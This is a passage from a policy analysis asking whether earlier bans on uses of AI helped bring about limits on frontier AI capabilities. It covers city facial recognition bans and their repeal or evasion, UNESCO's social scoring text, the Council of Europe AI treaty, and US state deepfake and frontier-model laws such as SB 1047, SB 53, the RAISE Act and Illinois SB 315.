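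Cities copied one another's laws. In 2018 Berkeley passed an ordinance requiring city agencies to justify new surveillance tools and get the council's permission. San Francisco modelled its law on Berkeley's and added a ban on face recognition. A Berkeley council member then cited San Francisco's decision when she proposed the same ban in Berkeley (City of Berkeley, *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*, 2019). This is fairly direct evidence that one city's law influenced another's, and that an oversight law can help lead to a ban.

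Campaign groups made the bans easier to copy. The digital-rights group EFF published a model bill, and other advocates promoted a model law on police surveillance in general. According to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills*, 14 cities had adopted the general law in some form by the time New York did. In Massachusetts, the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) launched a campaign for local bans in June 2019. Somerville passed one that month, and Cambridge, Springfield and Boston followed within a year, according to a timeline by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2023). Worcester later became the eighth municipality in the state to pass a ban.

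The campaigners also had good arguments and good timing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, found that algorithms misidentified African-American and Asian faces up to 100 times more often than white faces (Tuxford 2020, *Should cities ban facial recognition technology?*). The Black Lives Matter protests then made racial bias in policing a national issue. Councils had fewer opponents to overcome because some companies had backed away from the market. According to press reports cited in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020), a major maker of police body cameras renounced facial recognition in 2019, and large technology companies retreated from sales to police.

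The bans did not spread to every city where people demanded them. Detroit's police had used facial recognition under a contract with DataWorks Plus since 2017. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) reports that years of organising against it ended in a renewed contract and a policy with a loophole. Tawana Petty had told the council in September 2020 that "predominately white cities" were banning the technology. Minneapolis, by contrast, passed its ban by 13 votes to 0. Detroit is only one case, but it fits the critics' view that a ban is much harder to pass when a powerful agency already relies on what the ban would prohibit.

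Bans stopped spreading after 2021, and Biometric Update found no new ones in 2022 or the first half of 2023. In its *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), the Security Industry Association, a trade group that lobbies for suppliers, counts 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states with laws on the technology, but some of these laws only set conditions on its use. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts 15 states that limited police use by the end of 2024, so the totals evidently depend on what counts as a limit. In an earlier count that covered only bans on police use, the Security Industry Association listed 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont.

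If each ban had made the next one easier, the bans should have kept spreading for longer. The protests and the error-rate findings reached many cities at about the same time, and could by themselves explain much of the rise and fall. Later cities copied earlier ordinances, so the early bans helped with the drafting and perhaps with the argument, but councils might have acted without them.

### Police who ask someone else to search

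A city's ban on facial recognition searches by its own police doesn't apply to police in the next town. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said that police could still get results from other agencies or, in some cases, from businesses. Pittsburgh's ordinance, for example, exempts databases and technology that another government entity operates. Ricky Burgess, a council member, voted for the ordinance under protest and told his colleagues that it "does not stop facial recognition."

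EFF had warned of this and urged cities to ban the use of results from outside searches as well. San Francisco did so, but in 2020 its police still received a name from one. They had circulated a photograph of a suspect in a shooting case, and a regional intelligence centre that the ban did not cover ran it through its own software. The police said several officers had already recognised the man. Local officials objected, and the department said it would not use such identifications in future.

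The Washington Post later found that San Francisco's police had outsourced at least five facial recognition searches and Austin's police 13, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Austin also prohibits its police from using results from outside searches, with some exceptions. Austin officers emailed a colleague in the suburb of Leander, who had an account with the face search company Clearview AI, and some of the searches led to arrests. None of San Francisco's searches produced a match. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said police were "using it but not saying they are using it."

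San Francisco's amendment of December 2019 limited its ban to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device." The ban probably still covers a search on another agency's computer, because the same ordinance forbids departments to request the results. But read literally, the amendment leaves such a search out, so it may have made the ban easier to evade.

Evasion matters less under these bans than it would under a capability ban, because each face search affects only one investigation. Kim and Joo found that police solved significantly fewer crimes after full bans, and that the effect was uniform across races and genders. If they are right, the bans restrained police despite the evasion. However, many of the bans date from 2020, when the pandemic and the protests also changed policing, so their effect is hard to isolate.

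### Repeal and retreat

Virginia's ban on local police use lasted about a year. Legislators passed it in 2021 with little input from facial recognition companies, but the companies' lobbyists came prepared in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). Since July 2022, police there have been allowed to use any tool that scores at least 98 percent in a NIST accuracy test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. Virginia still bars real-time surveillance, and officers who misuse the technology can face a misdemeanour charge. Lashrecse Aird, who led the campaign for the ban, said the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country. This fits Patashnik's account of countermobilisation and suggests that a ban may not last if it catches an industry unprepared.

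New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. After homicide reports rose 67 percent over two years, the police superintendent asked the council to repeal the ban, and the mayor signed the repeal on 28 July 2022, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). The council repealed the ban without evidence that it had let any criminal escape. At the hearing, a police official admitted that he did not know how often the department had used facial recognition before the ban, or whether it had led to any arrests, according to Coda Story.

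Vermont, the last state with a near-total ban on police use of facial recognition, added an exception in 2021 for investigating child sex crimes. California's 2019 ban on the technology in police body cameras was due to expire on 1 January 2023 because state senators had insisted on an end date. By May 2022, police were resisting the ACLU's effort to make that ban permanent.

San Francisco voters weakened the city's law in March 2024 by approving Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance tool for a year before they submit a policy for approval. It also exempts police drones and public safety cameras from the city code's surveillance chapter if other parts of the code provide for it. Mission Local reported before the vote that these cameras and drones could therefore include facial recognition. The ban that the Board of Supervisors passed in 2019 is still in the code and applies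 to everything else. Crime was falling at the time of the vote, with property crime down 30 percent since the previous September, according to figures from the mayor's office that KQED reported. Public concern about crime may matter more to the survival of these bans than the crime rate does.

Better technology also weakened the case for the bans. Cities restricted only the use of facial recognition, so companies kept improving their products, and by 2022 NIST was reporting significant progress in accuracy across the industry. Test results still conflicted, since another federal agency found that major tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans. But a ban based on a product's errors becomes harder to defend as those errors decline. Bans on frontier capabilities should be less vulnerable to this, because their supporters fear that models will become too capable, and improvements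 strengthen that argument.

### Plate readers and the second wave

In February 2026 Milwaukee's police chief banned facial recognition throughout his department. Jannene (2026) reports in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* that the police had been asking other agencies to run searches for them. The commission that oversees the department threatened to step in after residents testified against the technology for more than three hours. The department called its decision a voluntary moratorium, so a later chief could presumably end it without a vote.

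Most of the recent campaigns concern automated licence plate readers, especially Flock Safety's. In October 2026 the city council in Bloomington, Indiana, voted unanimously to ban them, and Tempe, Arizona, did so by 6 votes to 1. City employees in Tempe who break the ban can lose their jobs or face civil or criminal penalties, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban automated license plate reader cameras* (2026). This makes Tempe's ban stricter than San Francisco's ban on face recognition. A city council committee in San Diego backed a similar ban the following week, but the mayor opposes it and can veto it, as KPBS reported in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026). He argues, as police did in New Orleans, that the cameras help solve serious crimes.

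None of these cities is on EFF's list of places that banned facial recognition, though the list is incomplete. They seem to have acted out of new alarm about who can search the data, especially federal immigration officers. Isabel Piedmont-Smith, who co-sponsored Bloomington's ordinance, said it would help protect residents from "government overreach," according to Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026). The earlier bans may have made the idea familiar, but they do not seem to have been the main cause even of bans on a closely related police tool.

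### Whether the campaigns reached wider AI law

No city's facial recognition ban seems to have supplied the coalition or the text for later limits on frontier models. The nearest example is in Pflugerville, Texas, which passed an ordinance called the SAFE Act after cancelling its Flock contract. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*, the city may not use facial recognition or social scoring without the council's authorisation, and AI may not replace human judgment in significant decisions. Suppliers also need the council's approval before they train general-purpose AI models on city data. This last rule affects the developers of such models, but it only denies them one city's records and does not limit what they may build.

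When Portland passed its rule for businesses, it prepared for broader rules by creating a new title in the city code called "Digital Justice." In September 2022 the title still contained only the chapter on face recognition, according to the City of Portland's *Title 34 Digital Justice* (2022).

Cities have little power over companies that train models elsewhere, which is probably one reason these campaigns went no further. The groups' aims may be another. They opposed facial recognition because they distrust government surveillance, and a capability ban would need inspectors with access to data centres and records of who owns advanced chips. Some of the people who won the city bans might well oppose that.

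## The UNESCO text on social scoring and the Council of Europe treaty

No AI prohibition has the support of more governments than a sentence in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reads in part, "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the text in November 2021. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Campaigners cite both as precedents, but the UNESCO text is voluntary and the treaty contains no list of bans.

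### What UNESCO's members adopted

The sentence on social scoring ends a paragraph about choosing AI methods in proportion to their purpose, and it doesn't define social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO recommends that member states apply the whole text "on a voluntary basis", using whatever laws or other measures their constitutions allow. The General Conference adopts recommendations by vote, and governments don't sign or ratify them, so a state that ignores one doesn't break a treaty.

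UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit each recommendation to their national authorities within a year and to report on what they have done. But governments write these reports themselves, so one with a large surveillance network could report on its new courses in AI ethics and leave the network out. Under the Recommendation, governments should monitor their AI policies "credibly and transparently", according to their own conditions and systems of government. UNESCO offers help, including methods for assessing an AI system's ethical impact and a country's readiness to govern AI.

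All 193 UNESCO member states agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but none of them promised to stop. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* calls this agreement a prohibition, which is too strong. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the member states included countries known to use AI for mass surveillance.

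The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, was also not among the 193 states that adopted the text. It had no vote because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until July 2023. In 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

### What China accepted

China, a UNESCO member in 2021, accepted the sentence along with the other members. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the text, called social scoring and mass surveillance technologies invasive but did not name any country or company that used them, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. China had published its own ethical guidelines for AI more than a month earlier.

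China's social credit system, which many people outside the country would assume the sentence condemns, consists mostly of records that courts and regulators keep on companies and individuals and share with one another. The Chinese government set out the system in a 2014 plan, and it has never given every citizen a national rating. The best-known part is a court blacklist of people who fail to obey judgments, usually by not paying their debts. People on the list can be barred from buying plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. A few cities have gone further, including Rongcheng, in Shandong province, which gave its residents points and then added or deducted some according to their conduct. Clerks can do most of this with a database and little or no AI.

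A Chinese official could therefore endorse UNESCO's sentence and keep the system, by arguing that it blacklists people rather than scoring them and that court clerks do the work rather than AI. The points schemes are harder to defend, though a city that runs one without AI could still argue that the sentence doesn't apply. Mass surveillance is harder still to defend, because Chinese police use facial recognition on a large scale and an official would have to argue that this is ordinary policing. Since UNESCO lets its members decide what "social scoring" and "mass surveillance" mean, nobody has the authority to reject these arguments.

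The Chinese scholars Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, signed the Global Call, a campaign that presents the UNESCO sentence as a model. The campaign endorses no specific red line, so their signatures are not a criticism of the social credit system.

China's acceptance of the UNESCO text is weak evidence that it would agree to limits on frontier models, because a government that can decide what a rule covers and faces no inspection has little reason to refuse the rule.

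### What the text has changed

It is hard to point to any state that gave up a practice because of UNESCO's sentence. The EU, the obvious candidate, now has a binding ban on social scoring, but the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its text. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch compared the two texts in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* and regretted that the Commission's draft lacked UNESCO's language on mass surveillance. The two texts probably grew out of the same debate.

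The Recommendation may have had more effect on institutions. UNESCO runs an observatory on AI ethics and governance, which has a network of academics and civil society groups. One of the network's subgroups now works on international red lines for AI, and according to the Global Call it has spent months identifying and refining possible ones. The subgroup does link the Recommendation, which includes a use ban, to work on wider limits, though weakly. It cannot commit governments, and its members could have met elsewhere, as the campaign's own workshops show.

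The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) also lists the text, along with the EU AI Act, among the documents that the treaty's negotiators took into account. The negotiators therefore had two models for a ban on social scoring but did not use either.

### A binding treaty without bans

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires parties to ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations, but China did not.

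Article 16 comes closest to a prohibition. It requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party may conclude that no ban is needed. If it considers social scoring compatible with these principles, it does not have to carry out the assessment for that use.

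The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of national legislators, considered a stronger version before the treaty was final. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, proposed requiring parties to set up "mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or limitations" on such uses, but governments kept the duty to assess. Even her version named no banned use, so the Assembly and the governments disagreed about whether states must have the means to impose bans.

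Other parts of the treaty are just as flexible. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures to address the risks of AI, so a state with adequate existing laws can comply without passing new ones. The Council of Europe says the treaty is not intended to create new human rights or to regulate AI technologies as such.

Article 3 lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law, and excludes national defence from the treaty altogether. Ævarsdóttir wanted to delete the defence exclusion and limit the security exemption to activities "necessary" for national security, but neither change made it into the final text. Mass surveillance by an intelligence agency can therefore fall outside the binding treaty, even though UNESCO's members had rejected mass surveillance three years earlier.

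Each party also chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles to private companies directly or take other measures that serve the treaty's purpose. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. Ævarsdóttir called this arrangement "a significant loophole", since private companies develop many AI systems. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) likewise expects the exemptions for business and national security to limit the treaty's effect.

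The treaty has two further limits as a basis for a capability ban. Article 16 concerns uses of AI, so even a party that took its duty seriously would look for uses to ban rather than capabilities. Article 3, much like the EU AI Act, excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Negotiators considered naming the problem of state surveillance. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a December 2023 draft containing three alternative wordings in square brackets, which usually show that negotiators have not agreed. The bluntest wording referred to the "documented and ongoing use" of AI by some states for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. The drafters kept a concern about repressive uses but put it in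 the preamble, which imposes no duties.

### Signatures and ratifications

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the treaty. It did so on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

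The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. A three-month waiting period follows the fifth ratification, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the next month. If four more signatories ratified it in December 2026, it would not bind anyone until April 2027.

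The EU's ratification changes little inside the EU, because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. American ratification looks unlikely. The United States signed the treaty under President Biden, on the day it opened for signature. But in 2026 the Trump administration withdrew from two Council of Europe bodies, one that advises on constitutional law and one that monitors corruption, according to the Associated Press's *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

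The organisers of the Global Call describe the treaty as "establishing binding rules for its signatories", which is not yet true. A state that has signed but not ratified must only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far works as a signal. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that, on this view, governments improve their reputation by signing, while the wording is loose enough that signing alone does not force them to change their own rules. If the treaty entered into force, the parties would meet regularly to interpret it and monitor how governments carry it out, but the meeting would not be a court and could not punish anyone.

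### Wide agreement, binding force and actual bans

The UNESCO text against social scoring has wide agreement but is not binding, and the binding Council of Europe treaty contains no prohibitions. Two texts are not enough to show that governments accept AI bans only when they can ignore them. The treaty's negotiators may never have tried to agree on a list of bans, because the Council of Europe's ministers had asked for an instrument based on "general common principles" and "conducive to innovation". The EU AI Act also shows that governments can agree on binding AI bans, although the EU's 27 member states already share a parliament and a court.

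The pattern also appears within countries. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the provisions on general-purpose AI in the 20 jurisdictions they studied were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as strategies and guidance, which are easier to adopt and to abandon.

A ban on a frontier AI capability would have to be both widely accepted and binding, since rival governments would all have to comply. The United States and China matter most here, and neither text has the backing of both. China accepted UNESCO's sentence on social scoring while the United States was absent, and the United States signed a treaty that China had no part in negotiating. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* predicts that a future UN agreement on AI would run into similar trouble, and compares it to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty is binding and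 sweeping, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Campaigners can reply that voluntary texts have led to binding law before. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a non-binding statement of principles. In 1966 it adopted two treaties, the International Covenants, which turned most of the rights in the Declaration into legal obligations when they entered into force in 1976. On that timescale, it is far too early to dismiss a sentence that UNESCO adopted in 2021.

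The example helps a ban on social scoring more than a ban on frontier capabilities. The Covenants mostly made binding what the Declaration had already listed, so the comparable outcome would be a treaty against social scoring and mass surveillance. Such a treaty could take decades, and the most important states might still not join. China signed the Covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. If voluntary texts help bring about binding ones on the same subject, campaigners for capability bans probably have more to gain from the call for control of frontier models that 22 political leaders backed in September 2026 than from the UNESCO text.

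## From deepfake and biometric laws to frontier-model laws in US states

A large state, unlike a city, can set conditions for any developer that wants to do business there. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier models since 2025. By then almost every state had restricted some use of AI, usually making fake images, so the states are a good place to check whether use bans lead to limits on capabilities.

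### The earlier laws

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Companies must get people's written consent before collecting their fingerprints or face scans, and people can sue companies that don't. The act bans selling the data, but otherwise it sets conditions on collecting it without prohibiting it.

In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video (a realistic fake made with AI) in the 30 days before an election in order to hurt a candidate or sway the result. California passed a similar law that year covering the last 60 days. Only five states had a law on election deepfakes before 2024, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Twenty-nine had one in effect by August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Most of these laws only require a label, but Minnesota and Texas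 prohibit political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland prohibits them all year.

Legislators were more willing to act against fake sexual images. The number of states with a law on such images rose from 32 to 45 in the first half of 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025). Congress followed in May 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent. The act leaves the state laws in force, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*.

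### What the frontier laws require

California's legislature passed the first frontier bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

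Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. They must also describe each new frontier model when they release it, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer writes the framework and can revise it. Before the bill passed, legislators merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

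New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now largely copies California's SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, rather than 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The act also forbids a large developer to build, release or run a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is formally a ban on development, but a company can avoid it by disclosing its owners and addresses and paying the fee, regardless of its model's capabilities.

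Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The state's House had passed it by 110 votes to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same template as the other two laws and takes effect on the same day as New York's. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) highlight that, unlike the other two laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. That duty begins in 2028, and repeat offenders face fines of up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

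None of these three laws forbids a capability. A developer can release a model that would help a novice make a pathogen, provided it publishes the required documents, keeps to its own framework and reports what goes wrong. (Other laws might still make it liable for the results.)

Texas comes closer to banning the development of some AI systems. A law that took effect there in 2026 prohibits developing AI that encourages people to commit suicide, harm themselves or others, or engage in crime, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Texas also passed one of the first deepfake laws, making it the best example of a state that moved from banning a use to restricting developers. But the 2026 law applies to what a system encourages people to do, regardless of its capabilities, so a crude chatbot could break it while a highly capable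 model complied.

### The ban on releasing dangerous models

SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have barred them from using such a model internally, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The bill was stricter on internal use than the EU's list of prohibited practices, which mostly does not apply to a model while it stays inside the company.

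The bill was milder than a capability ban. It would have let a developer build and keep a model, and release it if safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Harm would not have counted if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the state would have had to show that the model added something. The attorney general could have asked a court to block a release, but fines would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

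New York's legislators put a similar clause into the RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025. Under the clause, a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the act defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. She signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 removed the clause and the audit requirement. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

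So majorities in two legislatures voted to ban the release of the most dangerous models, but neither governor accepted the ban. Campaigners can take some encouragement from the votes. A provision that one state drops can also pass in another, as the audit requirement did in Illinois about three months after New York dropped it. But the law firms' summaries of the Illinois act do not mention a release ban.

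The governors' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the claim that earlier bans make later ones easier. On 17 September 2024 Newsom signed bills against election deepfakes, and twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047. He had just banned a use of AI but was no more willing to ban the release of a model, at least after what MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes as major lobbying campaigns by the technology industry.

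### Comparing the states

If use bans make frontier laws easier to pass, states that had a use ban early should be more likely to have a frontier law now. The table uses laws on sexual deepfakes as the use ban because they are the most common kind and mostly prohibit conduct, whereas laws on election deepfakes often require only a label. It counts those passed by the end of 2024, when no state had a frontier law.

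| | Frontier law by December 2026 | No frontier law | Share with a frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-deepfake law before 2025 (32 states) | 3 (California, Illinois, New York) | 29 | 9.4% |
| No such law before 2025 (18 states) | 0 | 18 | 0% |

All three frontier laws come from the 32 states with an early ban, as campaigners would expect. But three states picked at random would all come from that group about 25 percent of the time (32/50 × 31/49 × 30/48), and 29 of the 32 have not passed a frontier law. None of the three frontier laws forbids a capability.

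A later cut-off makes the comparison almost useless because so few states are left without a law on sexual deepfakes. By mid-2025, 45 states had one, so three states picked at random would all have had one 72 percent of the time.

States that passed election-deepfake laws early are more informative, because they had longer to build on them. Of the five states that had such a law before 2024, only California (20 percent) has a frontier law, compared with two of the other 45 (4 percent). If the three frontier states were chosen at random, at least one would be among those five about 28 percent of the time. The result for biometric privacy is similar. Texas and Washington passed biometric privacy laws after Illinois did, and neither has a frontier law. Massachusetts doesn't have one either, despite its eight municipal bans on facial recognition.

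Party control fits the pattern better. In 2025 Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 15 states, including California, New York and Illinois. The chance that three states picked at random would all be in that group is about 2 percent. That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because shared traits are easy to find after the fact. For example, all three are also among the six most populous states. Still, party control is a more obvious explanation than laws on fake nudes, which states of both parties have passed.

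Frontier-model laws may not remain limited to Democratic states. The Illinois House voted unanimously for its bill, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026 that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats won full control of six more states in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the next few years should help show whether party control or earlier deepfake laws better explain which states pass frontier laws. If those six states pass them and Republican states with equally old deepfake laws don't, the deepfake laws probably did little to help.

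The industry's presence in a state could make frontier-model laws easier or harder to pass. California has more leading developers than any other state, so it can regulate them easily and its legislators know them well. But City & State New York reports that the same developers obtained significant changes to SB 53 before it passed. Illinois, where none of the leading developers has its headquarters, was the first state to require audits. Public opinion could also have driven both kinds of law. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

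### Who copied from whom

The frontier laws clearly influenced one another. New York took its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled in significant part on the other two. A draft federal bill of June 2026 appears to draw on all three. This is good evidence that one frontier law makes the next one easier. But the parts these laws share, such as the computing threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk, have no counterpart in laws against fake nudes or unauthorised face scanning.

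SB 1047 contains one trace of deepfake law. The bill's official summary first describes an existing requirement that the state's Secretary of Government Operations study the spread of deepfakes, and the bill would have placed a new Board of Frontier Models in the same agency. Summaries of Californian bills routinely describe existing law, so this doesn't show that the study inspired the bill. At most, the agency seemed a suitable place for the board because it already had a smaller task in AI.

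The committees overlap somewhat more. The California Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection analysed both SB 1047 and SB 53, so legislators used to dealing with personal data also shaped the rules for frontier models. That experience may have made them more confident about regulating technology, but SB 53 still does not include SB 1047's ban on release.

Enforcement of the frontier-model laws mostly went to different institutions from those that enforce the earlier laws. New York chose its financial regulator, which already handles reports of cyber incidents at the companies it supervises. Illinois made its attorney general responsible for enforcing SB 315. The state's biometric act relies largely on private lawsuits, so it has produced many experienced lawyers but no inspectors who could move on to frontier models.

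New York legislators evidently did not need to ban social scoring before passing a frontier-model bill. In June 2025 the state Senate passed a bill that would have prohibited AI systems for social scoring, but the Assembly never voted on it, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature*. Both chambers passed the RAISE Act that month, with its ban on risky releases intact.

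### Free-speech rulings

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, posted a parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. California Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and that September he signed several deepfake bills. One of them, AB 2839, banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about elections and let almost anyone who received such content sue. Kohls's lawyers challenged the law minutes after Newsom signed it, by their own account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

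A federal judge blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He found that it discriminated against speech based on content and viewpoint, and that California should have tried fact-checking and rebuttal before censorship. He also found it too vague, partly because the state could not say whether Kohls's video was illegal. A second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block such content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) reports that California's appeal was still pending in July 2026. A third law, which only requires political committees to label AI-generated advertisements,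 survived. Courts have also struck down Hawaii's law on election deepfakes.

These rulings protect political speech, so they have little bearing on a ban on models that can design pathogens. But developers have begun to argue that designing an AI system is protected speech. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument in a lawsuit against a Colorado law on AI in hiring, housing and other important decisions. The Justice Department joined the suit on a different ground, equal protection, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled, so the argument remains untested there.

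The finding on vagueness may matter more to people who want a capability ban. A developer could ask a state to say in advance whether its new model posed an "unreasonable risk", just as Kohls's lawyers asked about his video. The state would struggle to answer without a test and a pass mark. Drafters can learn this from the deepfake cases, a benefit of a failed use ban that neither side of the debate usually counts.

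California now relies mainly on disclosure rules for both election deepfakes and frontier models. Court rulings against the state's deepfake bans could not have influenced SB 1047, because Newsom vetoed it three days before the first ruling. They could have influenced SB 53, but legislators already had the veto as a reason to avoid another ban.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Republicans in Washington have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to add pre-emption (a federal override of state law) to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over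 their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding.

The White House's March 2026 proposal to Congress treated AI uses and AI development differently. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that under the proposal, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could still enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect children. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a similar draft bill. For three years it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate how developers build models, but not laws on how people use them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

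Under such a law, a state could keep all its deepfake bans but lose the power to ban an AI capability. This weakens the argument that use bans make capability bans easier, since politicians can accept use bans and still insist that states not regulate the models themselves. Fiefia opposes broad pre-emption but favours a similar division, with states handling deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, and the federal government handling catastrophic risks.

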